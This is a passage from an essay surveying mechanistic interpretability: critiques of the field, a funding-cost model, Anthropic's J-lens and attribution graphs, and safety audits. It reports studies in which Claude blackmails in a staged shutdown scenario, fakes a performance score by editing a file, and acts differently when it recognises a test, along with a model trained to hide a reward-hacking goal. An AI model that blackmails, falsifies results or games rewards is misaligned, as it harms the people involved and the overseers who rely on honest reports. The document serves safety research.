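He also doubts that a complete list of features would make a model safe. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising dangerous objects. Deception could come from many harmless-looking parts working together, or from the model's interaction with the world. If so, checking every feature individually would not rule out bad behaviour, as Olah hopes it would, and finishing the programme would be worth less than its supporters believe.

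Segerie says he deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion. He also disagrees with the DeepMind team about what to do instead. He would put more effort into governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and public communication, and he thinks the world would ideally wait a few decades before building AGI. Someone could therefore accept his criticisms and conclude that pragmatic interpretability isn't worth much either.

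*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the field has failed because it started from the false assumption that AI models contain mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. Weather forecasters study large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a frontier model, whose parameters take up terabytes, to a paragraph. Any summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

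A complete account wouldn't have to fit in a paragraph, though. Engineers use manuals that nobody could memorise. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and it applies most to partial accounts, which the spinoffs depend on.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so the maps could not have shown what the model had learned. Another example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

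Only the Chinchilla study is much like the reverse-engineering programme. Saliency maps were never meant to give a complete account of a network, so their failure is weak evidence about whether such an account is possible. Hendrycks also has his own alternative to promote, representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing the circuits behind them. He reports using it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

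Stephen Casper has complained for years about the gap between interpretability research and its uses. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he asks why a field that hopes to make highly intelligent systems safe isn't producing tools that help more with real problems. According to Segerie, Casper also insists that engineers should judge different kinds of solutions by the same standards. Segerie cites researchers who found effective attacks on chatbots without studying the models' internals, and thinks the AI safety community would have been far more excited if the same attacks had come from interpretability.

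In May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would and wouldn't do. When the paper came out, he called its experiments brilliant, but in *EIS XIII* (2024) he wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was practical safety research or "safety washing", research that mainly makes a company look responsible. Even if his suspicion is correct, the tools could still work, and only comparisons with other methods can show whether they do.

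Christopher Potts was defending the field when he admitted that he had no safety success story to point to, which gives the admission particular weight. He wrote in August 2025 that safety had improved mostly through testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. He discusses the same excessively flattering version of ChatGPT that Goodfire uses to show what interpretability might have done. People noticed the problem from the chatbot's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible for the flattery.

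The DeepMind team has since pointed to a possible success story, Anthropic's use of steering to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. But the steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, so the case supports the pragmatic side more than the reverse-engineering programme.

### Spinoffs that speed up AI

Some spinoffs may do harm. Segerie worries that discoveries about how networks work will help make AI more capable before they help make it safe. Developers can easily measure whether a model has become faster or more accurate, but nobody has an equally clear measure of safety.

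His best example is the induction head, because understanding it helped researchers design better architectures. Potts, who counts the same result as a success for interpretability, names two of the designs, H3 and BASED.

Segerie also mentions the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. He says its concrete application so far has been to make models run faster, not to detect deception. This example is less convincing, because the paper he cites used a very similar method without mentioning the logit lens, and its researchers may have thought of the idea independently.

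The main reply is that such cases are rare. Segerie quotes the researcher Peter Barnett, who had seen only two papers that turned interpretability results into more capable language models, both from the same laboratory. Barnett's impression was that, apart from increases in scale, most progress came from people tinkering with designs and keeping what worked. But he also came to see that developers might start looking to interpretability for ideas, because tinkering gets more expensive as models grow.

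Building safety tools directly can speed up AI progress too. For example, a probe that catches invented answers makes a chatbot both safer and more useful to its owner. The interpretability programme deserves little credit for a safety tool that someone else was about to build. By the same counterfactual test, it deserves little blame for the improvements that induction heads inspired if tinkerers would soon have found them anyway.

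### Comparing the costs

Suppose a funder can spend a fixed sum on either the reverse-engineering programme or direct work on safety tools. The programme is the better choice if

$$pV+(1-c)S>D$$

Here *p* is the chance that the programme finishes in time to matter, and *V* is the value of finishing. *S* is the value of the spinoffs, and *c* is the share of that value that would have come anyway, so 1 − *c* is the counterfactual share. *D* is the value direct work would add for the same money.

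In an invented example, the long-horizon programme has a 5% chance of finishing (*p*) and finishing is worth 100 (*V*), so its expected value before spinoffs is 5. The spinoffs are worth 20 (*S*), and building safety tools directly is worth 12 (*D*). If 60% of the spinoffs' value would have come anyway (*c*), the spinoffs add 8 and the programme is worth 13, more than building the tools directly. If 80% would have come anyway, they add only 4 and the programme is worth 9, which is less. The two options are equal when *c* is 65%, because the spinoffs then add 7.

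So two people could agree about how good the tools are and how likely the programme is to finish, and still reach opposite conclusions because one puts *c* at 60% and the other at 80%. With these numbers, each percentage point added to *p* raises the break-even value of *c* by five points. At *p* = 12%, the programme does at least as well as building safety tools directly, even if every spinoff would have come anyway. Someone who expects AGI very soon should use a lower *p*, because the programme has less time to finish.

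Any harm the programme causes by speeding up AI progress has to be subtracted from its total. If it caused 2 units of harm that direct work wouldn't have caused, its total would fall from 13 to 11, which is less than direct work's total even with *c* at 60%.

*D* needs to be estimated as carefully as *S*, because companies have their own reasons to build cheap monitors, and some of the tools from direct work would also have appeared anyway. The *D* of 12 could represent tools worth 30, of which 60% would have appeared without the funder's money. If that share were 80%, *D* would be only 6, and the programme would be worth more, at 9 to 6, even with *c* at 80%. Likewise, *p* should measure only how much the money raises the chance of finishing, which for a single grant is much smaller than the whole field's chance of success.

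If the programme has no chance of finishing in time, *p* is zero and the condition becomes

$$(1-c)S>D$$

Both sides now measure the value of the extra tools that a fixed sum buys. Spinoffs can therefore justify a programme that will never finish only if the programme produces tools more efficiently than direct work does. In the example, this requires *c* to be below 40%. A programme can fail this test even if its tools are useful and some of them could not have been built without it.

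The programme could still be the better choice on these terms if the best tools are ones that nobody would have known to look for. The DeepMind team's concession about heavy tails matters here because an *S* of 20 could be the average of a 2% chance of a discovery worth 1,000 and a 98% chance of nothing. Such a programme would be worth as much on average as one that reliably produced tools worth 20, but it would look like a failure 49 times out of 50. A programme with no chance of a great discovery would look the same, so a funder can't tell from a few disappointing years which of the two they are paying for.

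## The view that understanding should not be judged by its tools

Some researchers object to comparing research programmes by the tools they produce, because they don't think tools are the purpose of interpretability. They welcome useful discoveries, but they would judge research into neural networks by how much people come to understand, which is also how physicists defend particle accelerators. The DeepMind team disagrees. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it proposes, "perhaps more controversially", that ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged like other approaches, by whether it helps with tasks.

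### Bau's three aims

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the team in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and published it as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He groups his lab's research under three aims. The adversarial aim is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, as a lie detector would. The empowerment aim is to help people continue to understand a world full of intelligent machines, for example by teaching them what an AI has learned that no human knew. The scientific aim is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that researchers have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

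Bau considers empowerment the most important aim and thinks the field neglects it, but his talk defends the scientific aim. Only the adversarial aim is directly about safety tools. A study that taught people new mathematics could fully succeed by Bau's standards even if it were of no use as a safety tool.

Bau argues for curiosity with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, which Bau treats as the pragmatic work of its day. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own within days, and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which Bau says he had no practical reason to do, and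 saw craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter.

A commenter, Davi, objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long struggled with the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others, and edited a paragraph to explain that Galileo already saw a compelling case for Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Another commenter, Dan, added that people become curious when they see a prospect of clear answers, and that there is now at least a faint prospect of clear answers to questions about thinking.

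After these amendments, Galileo looks less like a counterexample to the DeepMind team's advice. He had an important question and a new instrument, and he got results quickly, sketching the Moon in the same year he built the telescope. His telescope is also the reverse of a research spinoff, because it came from a practical craft and benefited science. Bau chose the story because it ended well, so a funder can't use it to estimate how often curious researchers find nothing.

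The DeepMind team accepts that its advice about choosing problems matters less to someone whose goal is scientific understanding. It still thinks such a person should test their insights, but the test can be a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply. Most scientists would accept such a test. Bau and the team disagree about whether a claim that passes it is worth having when it has no bearing on safety.

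### Breakthroughs nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more ambitious argument in a comment under the DeepMind post. The team wants researchers to have a theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to a good outcome, and to aim for results within about ten years. Ngo suspects that reasoning this way leads people away from important science. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory.

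Ngo also complained that many people in AI safety had adopted a "marginalist" mindset and stopped trying to solve the main problem. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress comes from marginalist approaches, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it.

Ngo and Shah could both be right about the history. Most progress may be incremental even if the greatest discoveries were unplanned, and some of that progress may depend on those discoveries. But a funder needs to know how likely an unplanned project is to lead to a great discovery, and neither estimates that.

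Ngo later regretted the word "marginalist" because it covered both work that mainly produces political results and engineering work to make models better aligned, and he doubts both. He wants more science, by which he means work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know in advance had worked. He thinks ambitious interpretability was science in this sense, while pragmatic interpretability nominally aims at engineering and may end up as politics. For example, research on stopping models from acting differently in tests could drift into gathering evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people would call science.

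Ngo and Shah also disagree about whether engineering helps on balance. Ngo thinks researchers must attempt something principled for their contribution to be robustly positive. The only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents work. Shah thinks engineering substantially reduces risk in aggregate, though he thinks any group in AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

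Shah was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks the chance of success, *p*, usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people's efforts improve. On such a curve, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks we are near the middle of the curve should expect many modest improvements to help. Shah allows for exceptions, such as a world where people can't tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's position is close to this exception, since he says he is confused about whether most safety work does good or harm.

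Another commenter objected that open-ended curiosity drove AI progress until recently, and so helped create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the shift to deep learning paused that effort in favour of results that were easier to measure. But interpretability can speed up AI progress too. The discovery of induction heads, for example, inspired better model designs, so it is hard to see why mechanistic interpretability should be robustly good when other safety work is not.

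### Keeping two scores

Even researchers who value understanding may neglect it if they have to compete on practical results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether a method improved a chosen metric, such as how often a model deceives people. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

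The post predicts that a field that tries to measure both its understanding and the performance of its tools will end up measuring only performance, because an improved number is the easiest kind of progress to recognise. Methods that use a model's internals also take more effort than black-box methods but have to beat them on the same metrics. Pragmatic interpretability could therefore improve those metrics more slowly than ordinary engineering and still fail to explain anything.

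The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. The method trains a language model to translate activations into readable text. Its developers warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that an explanation could describe things that aren't in the activation. The post concludes that the method fails as a way of understanding models and may also fail as a safety tool, since it could report that a model was thinking about a test when the model wasn't.

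This shows that a tool can look useful while explaining little, but not that competition drives out better explanations. To show that, we would need examples of good explanatory research that stopped because it lost to a simpler method, and the post doesn't give any.

The DeepMind team also has a partial safeguard against the trap. It insists on baseline comparisons for projects that contribute a new method, but for projects that contribute understanding, it mainly wants researchers to make surprising predictions and confirm them. The understanding has to be relevant to safety, however, so the team would still see little value in a fundamental discovery that isn't.

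### Exploring first and testing later

Jack Lindsey's exploratory work at Anthropic shows that research driven by curiosity can produce safety results. His team tries features, probes, steering and whatever else seems promising until it works out what is going on. It can often then turn the insight into a practical task.

The team began its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in a staged scenario. Researchers who started with a proxy task might have missed this. The obvious task would have been to stop the model from mentioning that the situation was a test, but many steering vectors do that without causing any blackmail. Choosing vectors because they increased blackmail would have been worse, because this might have created the bad behaviour instead of uncovering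 it.

The DeepMind team admires these results but doubts that most of its readers could work this way. Lindsey's team of five had good judgement, early access to frontier models, and private data such as transcripts from training. If those advantages explain the team's success, open-ended research suits a few teams inside AI companies better than the many academics who are drawn to it.

### A working memory inside Claude

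In July 2026, Lindsey's group published a discovery that started from a theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and we become aware of information when it enters a small workspace that many parts of the brain can use. We can usually put such information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for representations that the model could put into words.

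They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which calculates how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would affect the activations at the last layer. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gives a matrix for each layer, which turns an activation into a list of words:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

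Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The last three operations rescale the activation, score every token with the matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, and turn the scores into probabilities, as the model itself does to produce a word. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The logit lens, an older method that shows what a model would predict if it stopped early, is the same calculation without *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>.

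Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes researchers asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though Claude wrote only "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another example, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude misname the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

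The researchers call this collection of patterns the J-space. It is a small part of what Claude represents, but it has a large effect on what Claude can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one concept for another in each part separately, using changes of equal size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

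Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Lindsey's account of the discovery. According to Lindsey, the team was looking for representations that Claude could report, and found that the rest of the network used the same ones for flexible reasoning. The research was exploratory, but a theory guided it, so it fits Davi's version of Galileo better than Bau's original one.

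Neel Nanda, a leading advocate of pragmatic interpretability, also reviewed the paper and judged its science separately from its usefulness. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and called this by far the most interesting claim. He was only "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is a useful tool. He also noted that the lens mostly shows which intermediate results a model stores and reveals little about how the model computes them. The discovery therefore supports curiosity-driven research more than it supports the hope of a complete account.

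### The tools that followed

The J-lens was a new tool, and Anthropic released code for it with the paper. The researchers tried it on a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Claude had written anything. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the patterns for such words.

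Nanda warns that removing the patterns may simply have stopped Claude from writing that the scenario was a test, which would affect whatever it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because Claude originally never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 faked a performance score by editing the file that contained it, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. The edit was already visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence about intent. Nanda was more impressed by a case where Claude Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results. The lens showed "injection" and "fake", suggesting that the model thought the results were an attempt to manipulate it, an explanation that hadn't occurred to Nanda.

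He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations but less good at confirming them. It will miss some concepts, partly because it can find only those that correspond to a single token, and it will produce some false positives. But it is easier to build than an SAE, and he thought it worth reproducing for Gemini.

The paper also introduced a training method. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, without training its behaviour in the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often. This method is a more direct product of the new understanding than the lens, which the researchers needed to make the discovery. Nanda thinks various other theories could have suggested the same method, though,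 so the discovery may not deserve all the credit.

Some follow-up work didn't require access to a frontier model. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, using only 25 short texts. They reproduced several of the results but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or they had made mistakes. They also noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences. When they steered Qwen away from those tokens, it was more likely to miss a pun. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that researchers outside the frontier companies can do useful exploratory work once someone gives them a good tool.

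## Attribution graphs: what they show and how far they reach

Attribution graphs chart how features influence one another on a single prompt. They are meant to trace the steps that the J-lens leaves out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

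Lindsey and colleagues say they aim to reverse engineer how models work, partly so that people can judge whether the models are fit for use. Their graphs are therefore a direct test of whether an incomplete explanation of a network can already help make that network safer.

### Building a substitute

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder to stand in for the MLP neurons. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features replace the layer's computation, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activation it is given.

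Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the activation at layer ℓ, *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a sparsity penalty:

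$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so the penalty barely increases when an already strong feature becomes stronger. As a result, training is less likely to underestimate feature strengths than it is with a simple SAE penalty.

Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and a set of single-layer transcoders represents this as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders produced seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept step by step, the substitute model reaches the same result through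 a different computation.

### From a prompt to a graph

When the transcoder replaces the MLP layers, small errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy of the substitute model for each prompt. They measure the transcoder's error at each point and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. The copy's output matches the original model's exactly only because of these corrections.

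Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

$$e_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the strength of the source and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the total weight of the direct connections between them on this prompt. The target's input is the sum of these influences, and the target becomes active if the sum passes its threshold.

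In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1. A "Texas" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total is 1.7, so "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 0.5, so the graph predicts that "say Austin" should turn off when a researcher disables "Texas".

A short prompt can still produce a graph with millions of connections, so the next step is to prune it. The researchers ignore the signs of the influences and rescale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If *M* is the resulting table, then the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

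$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\cdots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path contributes 30%. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 40%. Researchers drop nodes and connections with little influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

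Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role on the prompt. For example, they might group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if all that matters is that the word begins with D. Finally, they change a group's strength inside the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

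### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also had direct connections to "Austin".

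To test the two-step route, the researchers set the "Dallas" features to negative values. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find Haiku's features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step matters, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California.

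### Planning a rhyme

The rhyme experiment was more of a surprise. Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

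Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". A similar change at any other token did not affect the last word. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line, because the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features that helped produce the word "like".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

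### How much the graphs leave out

Without the corrections added for each prompt, the substitute only roughly matches the original model. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the substitute picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

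Interventions provide a better check because they test the original model. A graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects on the second feature of disabling the first. The researchers also made the same changes to the corrected copy and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

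The published interventions are also a fairly lenient test of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. Some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically because of how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their impression, not a measured success rate. The published cases are successes, and even in those, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

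Many of the failures occur because the method freezes attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can use an induction head to predict "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended to that word. Older methods could explain that step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new one could be seen as a regression in this case. Similarly, when Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

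Ameisen and colleagues suggest extending the graphs to attention by tracing its causes to pairs of features. An attention head scores how strongly one token should draw on another by combining their activations. If the first activation is a sum of features with strengths *a*<sub>i</sub> and directions *d*<sub>i</sub>, and the second has strengths *b*<sub>j</sub> and directions *g*<sub>j</sub>, the score splits up as

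$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(d_i^{\top}W\,g_j\right)$$

where *W* belongs to the attention head. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered attention. With 100 active features at each token, however, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens, and the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads.

Other gaps matter especially for safety. Haiku refused a garbled request for a program that steals passwords, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The transcoder is trained on ordinary text and probably works poorly on strange inputs, which are what an attacker would use.

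By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but this method requires some idea of which prompts to compare.

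Labels are another source of error. Twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" shared no single "say during" feature, so researchers have to group narrower features by hand. When they tested addition features on every pair of numbers up to 99, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on text examples alone. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal, are likely to be worse.

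### Uses since March 2025

The companion paper included an early attempt to apply the method to safety. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores responses during training. These biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems followed by a verse about the poem. The trained model had also learned to keep its goal of exploiting these biases secret.

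Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same text without the chat format. Suppressing the bias features lowered the model's probability of starting an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In the chocolate case, the graph showed the bias features weakly promoting "chocolate" and ordinary recipe features promoting it more strongly. This suggests that training had created a specific habit as well as a general goal, and a developer might need to remove both. But the researchers already knew about the goal, so the exercise doesn't show that graphs would have uncovered it.

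The method has since become available outside Anthropic. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs, displays them in the same interface as the original papers, and lets users change features to test what they find. It requires a model that already has trained transcoders, and training them is a large part of the cost.

By February 2026, attribution graphs were also part of the safety assessment of a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" that staff experimented with, along with SAE features and models trained to describe activations in words. The assessment also relied on automated audits of thousands of transcripts, reviews of training data and outside testers. The graphs' inclusion is evidence that safety staff found them worth trying, but not that they caught or fixed a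 fault the other methods would have missed.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview listed recurring methods for studying the model's internals, including SAE features, steering, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and written descriptions of activations. Attribution graphs weren't on the list, though it wasn't presented as complete. In some cases, the researchers calculated how strongly each SAE feature affected the output. This identifies important features without tracing the steps between them, which may be enough when the aim is to recognise a worrying behaviour rather than explain it fully.

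### What simpler methods would have found

We can't tell from Haiku's answer about Dallas whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Changing Dallas to Oakland in the question doesn't help, since the model could have memorised both answers. Asking which state Dallas is in would show that the model knows the fact, but not that it used the fact to answer the original question.

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can also be misleading. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95, and its plausible explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph instead showed one set of features estimating the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the two combining to give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed the last digit of the answer but not its rough size.

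In other cases a simple test would have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, in a prompt suggesting that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed it working backwards from the hint, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the model consistently produced reasoning that led to the new answer. That test alone would have revealed the dependence on the hint, without any need to look inside the model. The graph added the intermediate division, but it couldn't explain why the model relied on the hint at all, because that depended on attention.

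Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can often test a hypothesis once somebody has it. For example, a probe could have looked for "rabbit" at the line break. They think coming up with the hypothesis is harder, and that graphs help most there. The rhyme result supports this view, because they had expected the model to improvise. They also say that a trained reader can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting later checks. That estimate covers only prompts where the method works, and excludes the time needed to train the transcoder.

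The researchers believe their attribution graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. But they didn't record their guesses beforehand or run a blind comparison, so their evidence can't show how much the graphs sped up their work.

### Evidence for a safety tool

The most obvious missing test is a blind comparison. Two equally skilled teams could investigate the same models, some with planted faults and some without. Both teams would have transcripts, prompts and probes, but only one would have attribution graphs. They would have the same budget, including the cost of training transcoders, and neither could choose only prompts on which graphs work well. If the team with graphs found more faults, or found them sooner without raising more false alarms, that would justify using the graphs.

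Such trials would also show how much reassurance to take from a graph that reveals nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important computation, so a clean result should reduce concern only modestly. If *p* is the prior probability that a model is dangerous and *d* is the chance that the method would detect the danger, then the probability after a clean result, assuming no false alarms, is

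$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 10%, the probability falls only to about 7.7% if *d* is 25%, but to about 0.6% if *d* is 95%. These figures are invented. The share of prompts on which a graph gives insight can't be used for *d*, because a model's worst behaviour might occur in the cases that graphs explain least well.

Repairs have to be tested separately, because suppressing a feature changes the response only during the intervention and a developer needs a lasting change. Suppose a graph suggests that a fault has two causes, as in the chocolate example. One developer could retrain the model to address both causes, while another retrained it using only transcripts of the faulty behaviour. If the first developer's model behaved better than the second's on new prompts and lost no useful abilities, that would be good evidence that tracing the mechanism had helped to fix the fault.

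## Auditing models through their internal features

When an auditor suspects that a model is hiding something, a list of the features active at the suspicious moment may be enough to suggest what is wrong. The auditor doesn't always need to trace how the model reached its answer, as an attribution graph tries to do. Researchers have also tested this approach blind, by planting secrets in models and seeing whether auditors could find them.

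### From a transcript to a hypothesis

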